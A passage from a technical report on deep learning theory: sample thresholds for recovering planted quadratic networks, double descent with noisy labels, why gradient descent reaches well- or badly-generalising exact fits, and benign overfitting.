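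Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call the other exact fits "spurious minima", but in this report's terminology they are global minima that predict badly. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches zero training loss from almost every start, so their threshold concerns only what a student network at zero loss has learned.

In simulations with eight inputs and one planted unit, the formula gives a threshold of 15 samples, and the typical run reached zero test error only above it. The simulations also computed paths of lowest loss from the student's starting weights to the planted network. With too few samples, part of the path had zero training loss but positive test loss, so the student had stopped at one of many exact fits to the training data.

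Extra width reduced the amount of data needed to learn a single quadratic unit. This problem is known as phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from the squares of its projections. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which gradient descent without extra width needed about 7d samples, compared with 2d for their wide students. The best known algorithm of another type needs about 1.13d.

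### Sharper thresholds for wide planted networks

The 2020 formula fails when k* grows in proportion to d, according to *The Nuclear Route*. For students with k ≥ d, that analysis uses a centred activation, (w·x)² − |w|², whose average over the inputs is zero. With ρ = k*/d below one and no label noise, the planted network becomes the only exact fit at

n = (d²/4)(1 + 2ρ − ρ²).

For ρ ≥ 1 the threshold is d²/2. A student trained with a vanishingly small weight decay needs fewer samples, because weight decay selects the exact fit whose matrix A has the smallest trace. That fit can be the planted matrix even when other exact fits exist. The following figures apply these formulas to 100 inputs and 20 planted units. A student with 100 units has 10,000 hidden weights, more than any of the sample sizes.

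| Event or count | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| 2020 formula for a unique exact fit | 1,890 |
| Vanishing weight decay finds the planted network | About 2,560 |
| The planted network is the only exact fit (centred activation) | 3,400 |
| Free entries of A | 5,050 |

*The Nuclear Route* rejects the 2020 formula because it gives a value below d²/4 (here 2,500), the number of random labels that such a student can fit. This objection mixes two activations, since the 2020 network is not centred. When the planted function is zero, the uncentred network needs only d samples, while the centred one needs about d²/4.

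An argument not taken from either paper suggests that the formula is nevertheless too low. Without centring, the average label gives the trace of A*, so all exact fits have nearly the same trace as the planted matrix. Once there are enough samples that the planted matrix is the only exact fit with the smallest trace, no other exact fit exists. The threshold without centring should therefore be the same as for vanishing weight decay, about 2,560 samples in the example. The two predictions are close at the sizes simulated in 2020. For 16 inputs and four planted units, the formula gives 70 samples and the weight-decay threshold is about 75, so the error would have been hard to detect in those simulations.

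Martin and colleagues extended the thresholds to students with fewer than d units. In the example, a student with 20 units, the planted width, needs about 1,800 samples when the weight decay is vanishingly small. The number of samples needed grows with width up to about 44 units, then stays at 2,560. Width has the opposite effect in phase retrieval, but there k* stays at one while d grows. Martin and colleagues note that their formulas do not reproduce the threshold of 2d in that limit, and suspect that the two regimes differ.

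Without weight decay, the exact fit that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. In simulations with a student of width 0.7d and a planted network of width 0.5d, test error depended strongly on the variance of the initial weights while many exact fits existed, but not once there were enough samples to make the fit unique. Martin and colleagues conjecture that, for students wider than (d + k*)/2, recovery without weight decay begins only at that sample threshold. With d = 100 inputs and k* = 20 planted units, recovery would then begin at 3,400 samples for any student with 60 or more units.

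### The peak where exact fitting begins

With noisy labels, test error can be highest in the smallest networks that fit the training data exactly. As the number of parameters grows, test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the size where training error reaches zero, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

Linear regression shows where the peak in test error comes from. Suppose a model has p independent standard Gaussian features and is trained on n < p − 1 samples, using the exact fit with the smallest weights. The weights must change to fit noise in the labels, and the change is large in directions where the feature matrix has small singular values. On average, the noise raises the test error by the noise variance times n/(p − n − 1). When p is below n − 1, no exact fit exists, and the factor for the least-squares fit is p/(n − p − 1). Both factors become very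 large as p approaches n.

The table evaluates the factor for 100 samples, at the parameter counts of networks with ten inputs and no biases.

| Hidden units | Parameters p | Added test error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 11.1 |
| 13 | 143 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 220 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 550 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 0.10 |

These numbers come from a linear model with random features, so for a network they indicate the shape of the effect but not its size. They also leave out the error from failing to capture part of the true function, which can grow with p.

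Quadratic networks show the same peak as the number of samples varies. In the calculations of *The Nuclear Route* with noisy labels, the test error develops a sharp cusp as weight decay goes to zero, at the largest sample size that the student can still fit exactly. Martin and colleagues also found the peak in gradient descent runs. Below this size, the student fits the noise too, and adding samples can make its predictions worse. Above it, the training loss can no longer reach zero, and the test error falls. Stronger weight decay reduced the overfitting, and with little label noise they saw no peak.

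*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier experiments on other networks, which also found that more label noise produced a higher peak in test error. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 ReLU units, trained on the MNIST digits. Once training error was negligible, test error fell steadily with width, and fell faster with more training data.

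This affects the choice of k. In the planted softplus experiment, whose labels had no noise, training became reliable at about 13 units. With noisy labels, a student of that size would probably be close enough to the double-descent peak to have raised test error, and a network several times wider would be safer. The alternative is to avoid an exact fit, for example by stopping training early. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is not expected with such techniques, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it.

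### Which exact fit training finds

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, tested whether most exact fits predict well, in which case the choice among them would hardly matter. They studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, by writing it as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinearity between them. For comparison, they drew random weights repeatedly until a draw fit the measurements.

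For linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations, this method provably gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is plausible because the entries of the random matrix become independent Gaussian variables in very wide products, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights, by contrast, generalises well in the same problem. Greater depth, unlike greater width, made random exact fits generalise better.

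The theorem does not cover softplus, ReLU or quadratic units, and experiments on ordinary networks have given conflicting results. Alexander and colleagues cite one study in which randomly chosen networks that fit the training data exactly were as accurate on new data as those found by gradient descent, and another in which they were less accurate, most clearly when the networks were wide.

Gradient descent can also reach an exact fit with poor test accuracy if it starts from bad weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained image classifiers on several corrupted copies of each training image, all with random labels. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent. ResNet18, a deep network, reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 both from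 a random start and after the random-label phase, but its test accuracy was 84.8 per cent in the first case and 56.0 per cent in the second.

In the second phase, the weights moved a relative distance of only about 0.2 from their starting point, compared with 0.95 from a random start, so training had changed the memorising network only enough to fit the correct labels. The same thing happened in a small fully connected ReLU network trained to classify two well-separated clouds of 50 points each. After training on random labels and then on the correct ones, it classified all the points correctly, but with an unnecessarily complicated boundary.

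Changes to the training procedure largely removed the drop in test accuracy caused by first training on random labels. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, test accuracy was 89.0 per cent after the random-label phase and 89.2 per cent from a random start. The corresponding figures were 83.2 and 87.4 per cent with weight decay alone, and 94.2 and 94.7 per cent with weight decay and randomly altered training images. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters more for good predictions than researchers had assumed.

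Stochastic gradient descent stops changing the weights once the training loss reaches zero, so it cannot by itself leave an exact fit that has poor accuracy on new data. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested adding noise to the labels during training, which keeps the weights moving. Starting from an exact fit with 48 per cent test accuracy, produced by the method of Liu and colleagues, training with this noise came within one percentage point of the test accuracy that ordinary training reaches from a random start.

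### Fitting noisy labels at little cost

Fitting noise exactly does not always make predictions on new data poor. A fit is benign if it reproduces all the noisy labels and its test error still approaches that of the best possible predictor as the number of training samples n grows. One way to get such a fit is to add very narrow spikes to a smooth estimate of the true function. Each spike makes the prediction match the noisy label at one training point, and new inputs almost never fall inside a spike.

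*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that gradient flow can produce such a function in a one-hidden-layer network. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension, the labels are bounded, and training changes the hidden weights and biases while the output signs stay fixed. In the paper's unusual initialization, a tiny share of the units start with Gaussian weights and learn the smooth part. Every other unit is active only on a small cap of the sphere, whose radius shrinks as n grows, so it can affect at most one training point.

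If the training points are far enough apart, the prediction separates into a smooth part and a set of spikes in the limit of large width. The smooth part approaches kernel ridge regression, a classical estimator that does not fit the noise, and the spikes fit the remaining error at the training points. If the caps have radius a/2, the root-mean-square size of the spikes on new inputs is at most √(n a^(d−1)), which tends to zero when a shrinks quickly enough. In a numerical illustration of this limit with three inputs, the excess test error fell from 14 per cent of the noise variance with 250 samples to 0.55 per cent with 4,000.

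For a schedule that gives an error of order 1/√n, the sufficient width grows faster than n⁸, and training time grows roughly as n³. With constants set to one, the sufficient width for 100 samples is more than 10¹⁶ units.

Networks trained from ordinary starting weights may not predict well on new data after fitting noisy labels exactly. Park and colleagues cite earlier results for several standard kernels in fixed dimension, including neural tangent kernels, where an exact fit to noisy labels leaves an excess error that does not vanish with more data. For some of these kernels, the excess stays proportional to the noise. Stopping early avoids the problem. They prove that, with a fixed kernel, fitting any fixed fraction of the noise takes an expected training time of order at least n, so a run that stops sooner leaves most of the noise unfitted.

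### The hope that most minima are equally good

Before these results, an influential explanation was that the choice of minimum hardly matters in large networks. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output. They assumed, among other simplifications, that every path has its own independent Gaussian input and is active with the same probability. The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet. In that model, nearly all local minima have a loss within a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band falls exponentially with the size of the network.

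"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" (Choromanska et al., 2015) concluded that most local minima of large networks perform about equally well on test data. It also argued that finding the global minimum takes exponentially long and is not worth the effort, because that minimum often overfits.

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" (Choromanska et al., 2015) reports experiments on networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, trained on MNIST digits reduced to 100 pixels. The experiments used 1,000 random starts, either in total or per size (the description is ambiguous). The test losses clustered more tightly as the networks grew. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 for 25 units to 0.41 for 500, so small differences in training loss became less useful for predicting test loss. Part of this decline may be due to the narrower range of training losses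 in large networks.

If the experiments used all 60,000 MNIST images, they did not cover networks with more parameters than samples, because even the largest network had only about 55,000 weights. Later evidence on such networks contradicts two of the conclusions. Gradient descent routinely reaches zero loss once p is somewhat above n, without an exponentially long search. An exact fit also does not imply overfitting, since the test error of the wide MNIST networks kept falling after they had fitted the data.

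The claim that minima are equivalent holds only for typical training runs. Liu and colleagues also observed that networks trained from independent random starts tend to predict equally well. But their random-label experiment shows that test accuracy can be almost 30 percentage points lower at other minima with perfect training accuracy, and that plain stochastic gradient descent stays near these minima if it starts there.
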